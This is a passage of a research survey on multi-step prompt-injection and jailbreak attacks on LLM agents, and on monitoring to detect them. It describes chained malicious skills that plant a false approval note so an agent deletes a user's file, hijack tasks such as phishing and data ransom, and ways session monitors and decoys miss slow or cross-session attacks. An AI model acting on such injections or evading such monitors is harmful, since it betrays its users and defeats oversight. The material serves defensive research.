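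The researchers used language models to plan such chains, check that every call worked in a simulated environment, and write ordinary-looking requests that would lead to the early calls. The agent under test received a prewritten conversation history in which it had already made those calls, rather than making them itself. The attacker then had up to three messages to get the agent to carry out the final step.

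Across 483 cases, eight agents running on models from mid-2025 or earlier took the final step 91.2% of the time on average. In the 390 cases that the researchers used to compare methods, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single message with the same final goal succeeded 72.8% of the time.

The 22-point difference probably overstates how much the earlier turns helped, because the single-turn attacker had one try at the final step and the multi-turn attacker had up to three. Over all 483 cases, the multi-turn attacker's average success was 80.0% on the first try and 91.2% after the third. The researchers also tried two other multi-turn methods, and both did worse than the single message, at 53.2% and 61.5%. They tested one of these on fewer cases and scored the other with a different judge, so the ranking is approximate. Still, it suggests that the content of the earlier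 turns matters more than their number.

In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (October 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues found a much larger difference when they spread an attack over several malicious skills. Skills are packages of instructions for particular kinds of work, which people share in public repositories and agents can load. While following one skill, the agent writes a note containing its real progress on the user's task and a false claim that the user has approved some further action. A later skill directs the agent to act on the note, for instance by deleting a file the user had asked it to keep.

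Across six models, the agent took the unwanted action in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. On two of the models, the researchers compared the chain with simpler versions, using 115 attempts for each.

| Version of the attack | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain of skills | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| Full chain, but the note says the action is not authorised | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Same instructions merged into one skill | 17.4% | 10.4% |
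| Attacker's goal stated outright in one skill | 3.5% | 3.5% |

This comparison is the best evidence that tests with a single poisoned document can miss a chain. On GPT-5.4, a merged version that put the attacker's goal in one skill succeeded in 4 of 115 attempts, compared with 97 for the full chain. The true difference may be smaller, because Dong and colleagues improved the full chain through trial runs and don't describe doing the same for the merged version. Merging also removed the note, so the comparison can't separate the note's effect from the effect of splitting up the instructions. Longer chains weren't always more successful. Adding a fifth skill that did nothing cut one attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 from 90.3% to 45.2%.

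Dong and colleagues also prove why the note is hard for an agent to judge. Suppose the agent decides from the note and its immediate surroundings alone. If $FA$ is the probability that it allows a forbidden action and $FD$ the probability that it refuses a permitted one, then

$$FA + FD \ge 1 - TV,$$

where $TV$ runs from 0, if the notes look the same in both cases, to 1, if the agent can always tell them apart. When the notes look the same, an agent that never allows a forbidden action must refuse every permitted one too. It can do better only by going back to the user's original request. A test that shows the model nothing except the last skill and the note therefore has no right answer, because either decision could be correct.

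The victim sends only one message in this attack, and the attacker sends none. It therefore counts as a single-turn attack, and a test that only added more chat turns would also miss it. The attacker learns nothing during the attack. The study assumes that the attacker already knows the user's type of task and the contents of the workspace, so any reconnaissance has to happen beforehand.

### Attacks that still work in one turn

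Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that multi-turn jailbreaks work little better than resending a single-turn jailbreak to get a fresh reply (resampling). Success in a jailbreak means getting a harmful answer, so the argument doesn't directly apply to attacks on an agent whose files or accounts change as the attack proceeds.

In a related test, Ha and colleagues combined the attacker's messages from each of the 537 human jailbreaks into one message, without the model's replies. They used three fixed layouts and sent the results to four chatbots.

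| Model | Original conversation | One message, range over three layouts | One message, best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

Merging each conversation into a single message made little difference on average. Of the twelve combinations of layout and model, six did better than the original conversations and six did worse, with an average gain of about 2 points. The last column, the paper's main result, appears to show that a single message does better than a conversation, but it uses the best of three layouts, which gives the attacker three tries.

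However, the human experts had already found these messages in live conversations, and the merged versions preserve what they discovered. The experiment therefore shows that a single-turn test can reproduce many multi-turn jailbreaks once somebody has found them, but not that single-turn attackers would have come up with them.

Merging the turns of an attack into one prompt doesn't always work, even on chatbots. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) split harmful requests into smaller questions and asked them over several turns. Putting the same questions into one turn made the answers much less harmful. The paper used different models and questions from Ha and colleagues, and either difference could explain the different results.

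*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compares the same attacks in single-turn and multi-turn form. The single-turn versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%, but the differences on some individual models were larger. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in one. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one, and a third of the time the single-turn version succeeded where the multi-turn one failed. Some of these differences would appear even if the researchers had run the same version twice, since a model's replies vary. But chance alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result on Claude 3 Opus, unless very few attacks succeeded.

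Another limitation of merging attacks on agents is that the merged message can't include facts the attacker hasn't learned yet. Unless the attacker already knows which entry the booking agent checks, they have to ask before they can put the whole fraud into one message. Merging also reveals the whole plan at once. In the chained-skills study, merging cut the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 84.3% to 17.4%, so the results from chatbots seem to carry over poorly to agents that work through several documents.

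### More tries

An attack that works only 5% of the time looks like a minor problem in a test that runs it once. If the attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The 64% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If the 5% average arises because the attack always works on one target in twenty and never on the others, repeating it 20 times still succeeds on only 5% of targets. If it works a fifth of the time on a quarter of targets and never on the rest, 20 attempts succeed on about 25% of all targets. The same average is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 5% to 64% after 20 attempts, and only repeated testing on the same targets can narrow that range.

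The same arithmetic applies to Chang and colleagues' results for open-weight models. Their conversations had five to ten turns, and each turn gave the attacker another chance. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of eight independent single messages would succeed, given each model's single-turn rate.

| Model | Single message | Conversation | Eight independent single messages |
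|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 86% | 66% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18% | 80% | 80% |
| Phi-4 | 6% | 54% | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6% | 40% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15% | 26% | 74% |
| Average | 13% | 64% | 64% |

The averages match almost exactly, but this is partly luck. The calculation is much too high for Gemma and 20 points too low for Qwen. It also assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are. Still, it shows that extra tries could produce a gap as large as Cisco's without any help from context or adaptation. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could resend the same prompt until it works. They list three and five repetitions of each prompt, which would have been the natural comparison for their conversations, as a subject for future research.

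*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures how repeated attempts affect the success rate of attacks on an agent. CAISI's staff used AgentDojo to test an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has long since superseded. They hid instructions for five malicious tasks, such as running an untrusted program or sending a stranger a login code, in content that the agent would read. The average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each task.

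Independent attempts with a 57% chance of success would almost never fail 25 times in a row. The 20% of attacks that still failed after 25 attempts therefore indicate that the agent resisted some attacks consistently. Repetition raised the success rate by 23 points, so a single-attempt test would seriously underestimate how often repeated attacks succeed, but the increase was far smaller than the simple formula predicts.

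Some of the reported success of multi-turn jailbreaks also comes from the number of tries. *MT-JailBench* tested five published methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 interactions per request and then with at most ten and no fresh starts. On GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while that of Crescendo, which gradually escalates its demands, stayed at about 24%. The choice of judge had a larger effect. When three automated judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, another method's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. The study included no single-turn attacks, but it shows that the success rates reported for two multi-turn attacks may differ mainly because one attacker had more tries or a more lenient judge.

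A defence can also look more effective when it is tested against only one attempt. *STAC* tested a defence that told an agent running GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits before every tool call. The defence lowered the attack's success rate on the first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, a reduction of about 29 percentage points. By the third message, the reduction was only about 7 points, from 93.4% to 86.7%.

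### Adapting to the replies

Attackers who see why an attempt failed can change the next one, so adaptation should raise success more than repetition does. In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo succeeded against the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

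These were still single-turn tests, in which each attempt was one injection in something the agent read. The attackers adapted their attacks beforehand. The original score was therefore low because the attacks were old, and adding turns might not have corrected it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which suggested to CAISI that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the target environment.

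The evidence on whether adapting during a conversation makes attacks more successful is mixed. The two most successful methods in *MT-JailBench*, under equal budgets and with all three judges in agreement, wrote each message after reading the model's last reply. On GPT-4o they succeeded on 67.3% and 59.8% of requests, compared with 44.7% for the best method that planned its messages in advance. The methods also differed in how they wrote their messages, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

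*SEMA* (2026) found contrary evidence when it trained a model to write a complete multi-turn jailbreak before the conversation began. This method had the highest single-attempt success rate in the paper's comparisons. Spreading a request over several turns can evidently help even when the attacker does not adapt to the replies.

*MultiBreak* (2026) also counts only first attempts, and reports that multi-turn conversations exposed more weaknesses than single messages with the same harmful aims. But the single messages came from a different attack method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from using multiple turns.

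Attackers need feedback to adapt, and they may get little of it from real agents. An attacker chatting with a public assistant sees every reply, but one who plants instructions on a web page may never learn whether an agent read them, unless the attack makes the agent contact a server the attacker controls.

### Carrying information forward

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested whether the early steps of an attack matter by removing the earliest messages from successful jailbreaks of up to five turns. They sent the remaining messages unchanged in a new conversation and looked for the shortest run of final messages that still worked about as well as the full attack.

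For 111 successful five-turn attacks, the shortest ending that still worked on its own averaged 51% of the original messages. For two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. The method may overstate how much an attacker can leave out, because each ending the researchers tried gave the attack another chance to succeed. Even so, a substantial part of each conversation seems to have been unnecessary by the time the attack succeeded.

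Earlier messages can make a jailbreak harder. When a jailbreak had failed after five turns, continuing the same conversation for five more raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points on average across six models. Starting a new conversation from the most promising point, with only the messages needed to reach it, raised the rate by 17.4 points. Earlier refusals may have made the models more cautious, though trimming the conversation also required extra queries to the model.

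Wei and colleagues stress that the attacker may still have needed the deleted messages to discover the later ones. An attacker who has tried five approaches knows which one the model does not refuse, and keeps that knowledge after closing the chat. The final conversation may therefore show no sign of the earlier stages. A single-turn test can include the resulting message only if the testers have done the same exploratory work.

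These experiments all tested chatbots, where the early messages mostly set a tone or test the limits. In an attack on an agent, an early step may reveal a file name or change a record, and the last step fails without it. *STAC* comes closest to testing this, in a smaller experiment that used real file and web-browsing tools with an agent running GPT-4.1. In the paper's main experiment, the attacker knew all the data in the environment. In the smaller one, the attacker saw only the tool schemas and had to discover the rest through tool calls.

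On 32 tasks, an attacker that improvised succeeded 12.5% of the time, while one that first planned an attack chain and tested it on the live tools succeeded 35.5% of the time. Both attackers had several turns, so the comparison measures the value of preparation. That preparation included a rehearsal that few outsiders could arrange on a victim's own system. Both success rates were far below the more than 90% in the main experiment, which suggests that attacks are considerably harder when the attacker has to discover the environment, although the tasks and tools also changed.

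More information did not always help the attacker. Its success rate fell by 7 to 10 points when the researchers gave it the exact wording of the agent's defensive instructions. It stopped keeping the conversation natural and openly tried to get around the defence, which the agent recognised more easily.

### How evaluators test agents now

Developers publish the results of safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates for one to 200 attempts, which is more informative than a single score. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had published success rates for repeated attempts. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests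 AI security.

A curve of attack success over 200 attempts is good evidence about the effect of persistence, but it doesn't show whether the attacker repeated the same injection or learned from earlier attempts. A benchmark ranking also doesn't show whether any of the attacks used information from an earlier step.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to make agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, with 22 models and both direct and indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later one limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models, made 67,634 submissions and succeeded 8,648 times.

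CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants hijacked every model at least once. Their success rate was 3.2% per chat or 12.8% per submission. The higher figure leaves out many of their failures, because they could try an attack several times before submitting it. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

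Competitions test adaptation well because participants see at once whether an attack has worked and can use what they learn to revise the next attempt. They learn mostly about the model and the scenario, though, and real victims rarely provide such prompt feedback. The organisers also hid the models' names, so participants couldn't look up attacks known to work on a given model. The results give the number of successful injections but don't show which ones depended on something the attacker had learned from the agent.

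*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of these competitions between late 2025 and August 2026, with tasks that involve coding, operating a computer and using other tools. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products. Reflection, which co-sponsors the contest, calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind to date. Attacks on complete products could reveal more about attack chains, since a product may have memory, permissions and other users' data for an attacker to discover.

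Some agent tests already include steps that depend on each other. In one of CAISI's five malicious tasks, the agent has to find out whom the user is meeting that day and send each person a phishing email with their name in it. In another, it has to identify the user's largest files, send them to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A single injection starts the whole sequence, and the agent gathers the information that the later steps need, so a single-turn test can measure reconnaissance that the agent does from inside the user's system.

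Tests with longer tasks, such as AgentLAB and APort Vault, let the attacker use one reply to shape the next message. In both, extra turns helped at least some attacks. In the attack on the booking agent, success depends on a fact from another conversation, and neither test shows how often this happens.

### What single-turn tests miss, understate and measure well

A single-turn test misses an attack whose last step needs something that the test doesn't supply, such as knowledge of the booking agent's payment check or a note written under an earlier skill. It misses most of the memory attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues collected for the same reason. Repeating the test won't reveal any of these attacks. A longer chat may not reveal them either, because the attack might need another document or a second session.

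A single-turn test can find attacks that work only occasionally, but it understates the risk from someone who keeps trying. Making more attempts on the same targets corrects this, and using newly written attacks corrects the separate error of relying on old ones. Much of the reported gap between single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks on chatbots could come from single-turn attacks that would succeed with more attempts. Existing experiments don't allow a precise estimate, because hardly any give single-turn and multi-turn attackers the same number of tries, the same goals and the same judge.

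Single-turn tests work well for measuring whether an agent obeys an injection that contains everything the attack needs, including instructions to look something up and act on it. They also require few enough resources to repeat after every change to the agent. They suit hard limits on tools, such as a payment check on the flights server, because a tester can try these limits directly and twenty turns of persuasion wouldn't change them.

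A developer can also test each step of a suspected chain separately. For the booking agent, one test would measure how often it reveals its payment check, and another how often it issues a free ticket to a customer who knows about the check. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the chain would succeed about 12% of the time. This estimate assumes that what the agent reveals is accurate and that the two results are independent, so it is worth running the complete chain at least occasionally to check the estimate.

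## Detecting an attack chain in an agent's activity

An agent's owner can look for attack chains in the records of what the agent does. Network defenders have searched their logs this way for more than twenty years, and false alarms have given them at least as much trouble as missed attacks.

### Linking alerts on a network

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic or a computer's logs and raises an alert when something resembles an attack. A single break-in may set off several alerts in different places, mixed with false ones, and an analyst has to work out which belong together. Alert correlation automates part of this work. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) divides it into ten steps. The early steps put alerts from different systems into one format, merge duplicates and check whether an attack could have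 succeeded.

A later step looks for sequences of alerts. One rule describes an intruder who scans a machine, breaks into it and then gains higher privileges. An alert about a scan opens a case for the scanned machines. An alert about a break-in on one of them moves the case to its next stage, and an alert about higher privileges moves it to the last. If 20 minutes pass without a related alert, the software closes the case.

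The software found the multi-step attacks in data sets built to contain them. It found none in records from a US Air Force research network, although Valeur and colleagues thought there were probably many. The alerts about scans lacked the addresses of the scanned machines, probably because of a mistake in exporting the data, so the rule couldn't connect any alerts.

The same rule would miss the attack on the booking agent, because an attacker who asks questions on Monday and books on Friday is far outside the 20 minutes. The rule also connects alerts by their victim. That works on a network with hundreds of machines, where a scan and a break-in on the same machine are probably related. But every customer of the booking agent talks to the same agent, so a shared victim doesn't show that two alerts are related. A monitor needs some other link, such as an account or a payment card.

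### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor flags 99% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones. The probability that a flagged session is really hostile is

$$\frac{0.0001\times0.99}{0.0001\times0.99+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.01.$$

About 1 alert in 100 is real. People tend to guess a much higher number because they overlook how many harmless sessions there are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson worked through these numbers for a medical test and then applied the reasoning to a small computer network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. For two thirds of its alerts to be real, even a system that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about 1 event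 in 100,000. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of its alerts would be real. Based on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, Axelsson expected most people to lose faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for two signs of an attack before raising an alert. Suppose each sign appears in 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and the two are independent. Both then appear in 81% of hostile sessions and 0.01% of harmless ones. If one session in 10,000 is hostile, about 45% of alerts are real.

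Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose the two signs are questions about the agent's tools and a run of failed tool calls. Some customers are curious about what an agent can do, so they ask questions and also try things that fail. If 1% of harmless users are curious in this way and show each sign half the time, each sign can still have an overall false alarm rate of 1%. The following example assumes a million sessions, 100 of them hostile.

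| Condition for an alert | Hostile sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign (99% detection) | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent signs (90% detection each) | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The same two signs, with curious users | 81 | 2,525 | 3% |

So a few curious users would undo most of the benefit. A second sign helps most when it has a different innocent explanation from the first.

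*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alerts, as a compromise between acting on every alert, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the system useless. Another option is to match the response to how likely the flagged person is to be an attacker. Blocking everyone the one-sign monitor flags would turn away about 10,000 customers to stop 99 attackers. Asking everyone flagged to confirm a payment on their phones would annoy customers much less and might stop most of those attackers.

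### HOLMES

*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) requires suspicious events to be causally connected, not just to occur on the same machine. An operating system can log every time a program reads a file, starts another program or opens a network connection. HOLMES turns these records into a graph of how information flows through the computer, and searches it for patterns based on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. It assigns each match a severity and one of seven kill-chain stages, and connects two matches only if information could have passed between them by a fairly short route.

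The score for a connected group of events is a product over the stages:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{7}s_i^{\,w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{10+i}{10}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the severity at stage $i$, for example 6 for moderate, 8 for high and 10 for critical, or 1 if HOLMES found nothing at that stage. Later stages have slightly larger weights. The factors multiply, so a critical event in a single stage scores at most $10^{1.7}$, or about 50, while one attack that went through five stages scored 1,163,881.

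The test data came from exercises organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A professional red team carried out nine attacks on seven computers while ordinary work continued, and the attacks made up less than 0.001% of 20 days of logs. The lowest score for an attack was 608, and the highest for harmless activity was 338. Any threshold between these scores would have separated the attacks from the harmless activity perfectly, but Milajerdi and colleagues could know that only after seeing the scores.

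A two-week live test was fairer, because the researchers set the threshold at 1,378 beforehand and didn't know what the red team would do. They noticed no missed attacks, but HOLMES raised some false alarms about administrators who logged in from unfamiliar addresses. In another two weeks of harmless activity, it raised none. The attack that scored 608 would have fallen below this higher threshold, although that attack was incomplete and had done no damage.

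Network administrators cause false alarms much as the curious customers do, because their work includes several things an intruder would do, and the steps really are connected. Milajerdi and colleagues suggest treating anything that follows an authenticated login as trusted. That would remove these alarms, but an intruder with a stolen password would be trusted too.

### Events in an agent's trajectory

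An agent's trajectory lacks the clear causal record that HOLMES depends on, such as an operating system's record of which program wrote a file. A language model processes all its input as one stream of text, and the log doesn't show which passage led it to call a tool. A monitor can sometimes trace this indirectly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes recording whether each input to a tool call came from the user's message or from an earlier tool's result, and treating any input of unknown origin as hostile.

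Four kinds of event seem worth recording.

| Event | Innocent explanation | More suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A customer wants to know what the agent can do | The questions concern input fields or raw tool output, or several calls fail in a row |
| Change of goal | The user has changed their mind | The agent starts a task nobody requested just after reading an outside document |
| Write to memory | The user has stated a preference | The text came from a web page and tells the agent what to do in future |
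| Outward transfer | The user wants to email a file to someone | The recipient is new and the agent has just read sensitive data |

The design by Narayan and colleagues includes five rules over such events. One detects reconnaissance followed directly by access to sensitive data, and only produces a warning for a person to review. Another detects a tool call that would send out data read by an earlier call, and blocks it. The rules apply to a sliding window of ten calls, on the grounds that documented attacks take four to seven. An attack could easily spread beyond that window if it is slow or the agent is busy. The monitor would also have to keep its own records, because the Model Context Protocol doesn't require anyone to log tool calls.

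These rules judge a sequence, whereas a message filter asks whether one message looks dangerous. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how every turn can stay below a filter's threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%$$

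of harmless twenty-message sessions.

Averaging the messages' scores doesn't work either. Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation* that twenty equally suspicious messages have the same average as one. Corll's formula combines the highest score in the conversation with the share of suspicious turns and the variety of suspicious things in them. In a test on 588 conversations with jailbreak attempts and 10,066 ordinary ones, it caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary conversations. About 82% of the alerts in that test were real attacks, but if only 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack, under 1% of the alerts would be real.

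### Results on agents

A monitor's performance depends heavily on whether it judges what people write or what the agent does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors on about 6,200 simulated records of agents at work. In some, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and in others, a tool result contains an injection. The table shows how many attacks four of the monitors caught when they could flag at most 10% of the harmless records. "In time" means that the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful but no later than the tool call that completed the attack.

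| What the monitor judges | Split requests: caught | In time | Injections: caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| What everyone has requested so far | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Suspicious passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

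The monitor that judged requests did well on split tasks but was useless against injections. Even its strictest setting flagged 63% of harmless records, in which the agent read an injection and ignored it. The malicious text appears in both successful and failed attacks, so only the agent's behaviour distinguishes them.

Most of the badly timed flags on split requests were too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt an agent that has done nothing wrong yet. Someone using the kill chain model might disagree, since many of the early flags were on preparatory steps, and the model is meant to help catch attacks during preparation. An early flag is fine if it only triggers closer monitoring, but it is a nuisance if it stops the session. There is also little time to wait. In the typical record, split requests took ten messages to go from the first harmful commitment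 to the completed attack, and injections took only two.

Monitoring can also lead to penalties for users whose requests the agent has already refused. When an agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28–48% of the sessions on most of the models tested. A single language model generated nearly all the text in the records, so results may differ for real conversations.

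#### Speed and cost

Using a second language model as a monitor takes time. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, borrowed a faster method from banks, which detect fraud by looking for patterns such as a burst of payments or a new device. Their detector calculates 42 numbers from a session, such as the time between the agent reading a sensitive file and sending something out, and gives them to a small statistical model.

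| Detector | Attack cases flagged | Attacks stopped before harm | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language-model filter, current message | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Language-model filter, last three turns | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Session detector | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The detectors checked each session after every turn, so they had several chances to catch an attack. The share of attacks stopped can therefore be higher than the share of cases flagged.

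The session detector had an advantage here because Yu and colleagues generated both the attacks and the harmless sessions from templates, and several of the detector's 42 numbers measure exactly the patterns in the four attack templates. Of its alerts, 90% were correct. If hostile and harmless cases were about equally common in the test, it flagged roughly 7% of the harmless ones, which is a lot for an agent with thousands of customers. The keyword filter did surprisingly well for something so simple and raised almost no false alarms.

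Rereading a conversation after every message also uses many tokens. If a session has 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, reading it once takes 100,000 tokens, but reading everything so far after each message takes about 5 million. *AgentTrust* (2026) reduces this by storing earlier results and sending only the changed parts to the language model when it can. It also checks tool calls against seven known dangerous sequences, such as gathering credentials. This check catches familiar attacks quickly but won't recognise a sequence that isn't on the list.

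*DriftNet* (2026) reports some of the best figures for a detector that reads whole trajectories, with 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms in a test on 1,722 trajectories. The detector must therefore have flagged at least 0.8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 1 session in 10,000 were hostile, at most about 1 alert in 80 would be real. Four of the missed attacks spread in several steps. The detector had given each a probability of 5.5% or less of being an attack, so a slightly lower threshold wouldn't have caught them.

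### Objections to session monitoring

Probing looks like ordinary use, and more computation won't help a monitor tell them apart. On the decoy tool server described earlier, only about 4% of the sources that used the protocol went on to attack. But a monitor can combine probing with later evidence. Suppose that half of all hostile sessions include questions about tools, compared with 5% of harmless ones. Such a question then makes an attack about ten times as likely, raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. That is far too low to justify blocking the customer, but it does justify checking their next booking more carefully.

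Attackers can also spread their steps over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) introduced a test for this, with 109 attack messages scattered over about 1,100 sessions. Each attack covers at least two kill-chain stages, so a detector can't succeed by monitoring a single session. If the attacker keeps using one account, the monitor can check that account's history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) calls this a stateful defence and acknowledges that attackers may respond by changing accounts.

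Changing accounts doesn't always help attackers avoid detection. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six red-teamers used 1,159 user IDs over two months to attack a monitor that compares activity across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated, even when the attackers changed IDs, because they reused variants of the same attack. Lockheed Martin observed the same pattern long ago: intruders repeat themselves. The result gives less reason for confidence about catching an attacker who asks a booking agent two ordinary questions from two accounts, since thousands of customers ask similar ones.

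Reconnaissance is a harder problem when it leaves no log, as when an attacker reads public documentation or studies a copy of the product. The defender loses the early warning, but a monitor can still detect the later stages if it doesn't require evidence of every stage. A rule that opens a case only after a scan would fail, but HOLMES multiplies together the scores of whichever stages it detects. If the internal reconnaissance had gone undetected, the attack that scored 1,163,881 would still have scored about 63,000.

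The privacy objection gets stronger as monitoring improves. To connect a Monday chat to a Friday booking, a company has to keep the chat and know who took part. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and treat its false alarms as an ethical issue. Yu and colleagues note that fraud detection relies on sensitive details such as internet addresses, device fingerprints and login times. A company could keep only the numbers its detector needs and delete most of the text sooner, but it would then have less evidence to show an investigator or to clear a customer it had wrongly accused. Keeping records for a long time is probably not worth the intrusion for an agent that only tracks parcels.

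### Decoys and canary tokens

Defenders can get a clearer signal by planting false data that nobody has a good reason to use. A canary token, or honeytoken, is a piece of such data, such as a password or database entry, that alerts its owner when someone uses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea from Spitzner's early work on fake accounts, files, records and credentials to honeywords, decoy passwords that Juels and Rivest proposed for databases. If a thief steals the database and tries a honeyword, the server raises an alarm. The online service Canarytokens later made such traps easy to set up.

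If an attacker can't tell real credentials from false ones, the chance of an alarm is simple to estimate. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, consider an agent whose input contains $m$ real credentials and $k$ false ones. If the attacker extracts one at random and the monitor misses a leaked decoy with probability $\beta$, then

$$P(\text{alarm})=\frac{k}{m+k}(1-\beta).$$

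If an agent picks at random from one real credential and four decoys, and the monitor misses 5% of decoy uses, the chance of detecting it is 76%. This estimate no longer holds if something nearby reveals which credential works. Chauhan and Revankar also tried adding up the estimated amount of secret information an agent leaked over a conversation. In 50 synthetic conversations, this caught slow leaks that checks on individual turns missed, but they describe the result as preliminary.

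Some traditional traps work badly with language models. A canary document, for example, contacts its owner's server when somebody opens it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) explains that services that feed documents to a model typically remove the active parts, so the document never contacts the server.

Attackers can also ignore decoys. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had AI agents attack a mock web service. In two sessions with decoys next to a real leaked key, the agent ignored the decoys, took the key and exported the records. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a false one. In a later test, the agents used the false key in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut them off each time. Some attackers may also learn to recognise traps. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that one automated attacker identified honeypots correctly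 97% of the time when its prompt included clues about them, and 19% of the time without the clues.

Decoys are supposed to avoid the base-rate problem because innocent users never touch them, but legitimate AI agents can trigger them because agents try things that look useful, whoever they work for. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found instead, and lost its access. Such results make it hard to accept the claim in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that any call to a decoy tool can count as a confirmed injection, with 100% precision. Because of these false alarms, Ghifiardi recommends mild, reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block in these tests.

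A decoy could help the company connect the booking agent's sessions. The agent's internal documents might contain a fake approval code that is different in each session. If someone used Monday's code on Friday, the company would know which conversation it came from, even if the customer had changed accounts. An honest customer might also try a code that the agent had volunteered, so using one would be a good reason to investigate the booking but not proof of fraud.

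### Monitoring compared with hard limits

Ghifiardi also measured what detection adds once a defender has fixed the underlying weakness. A small language model made 20 attempts to steal records in each of three versions of the service.

| Version of the service | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
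| Real key replaced by a false one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

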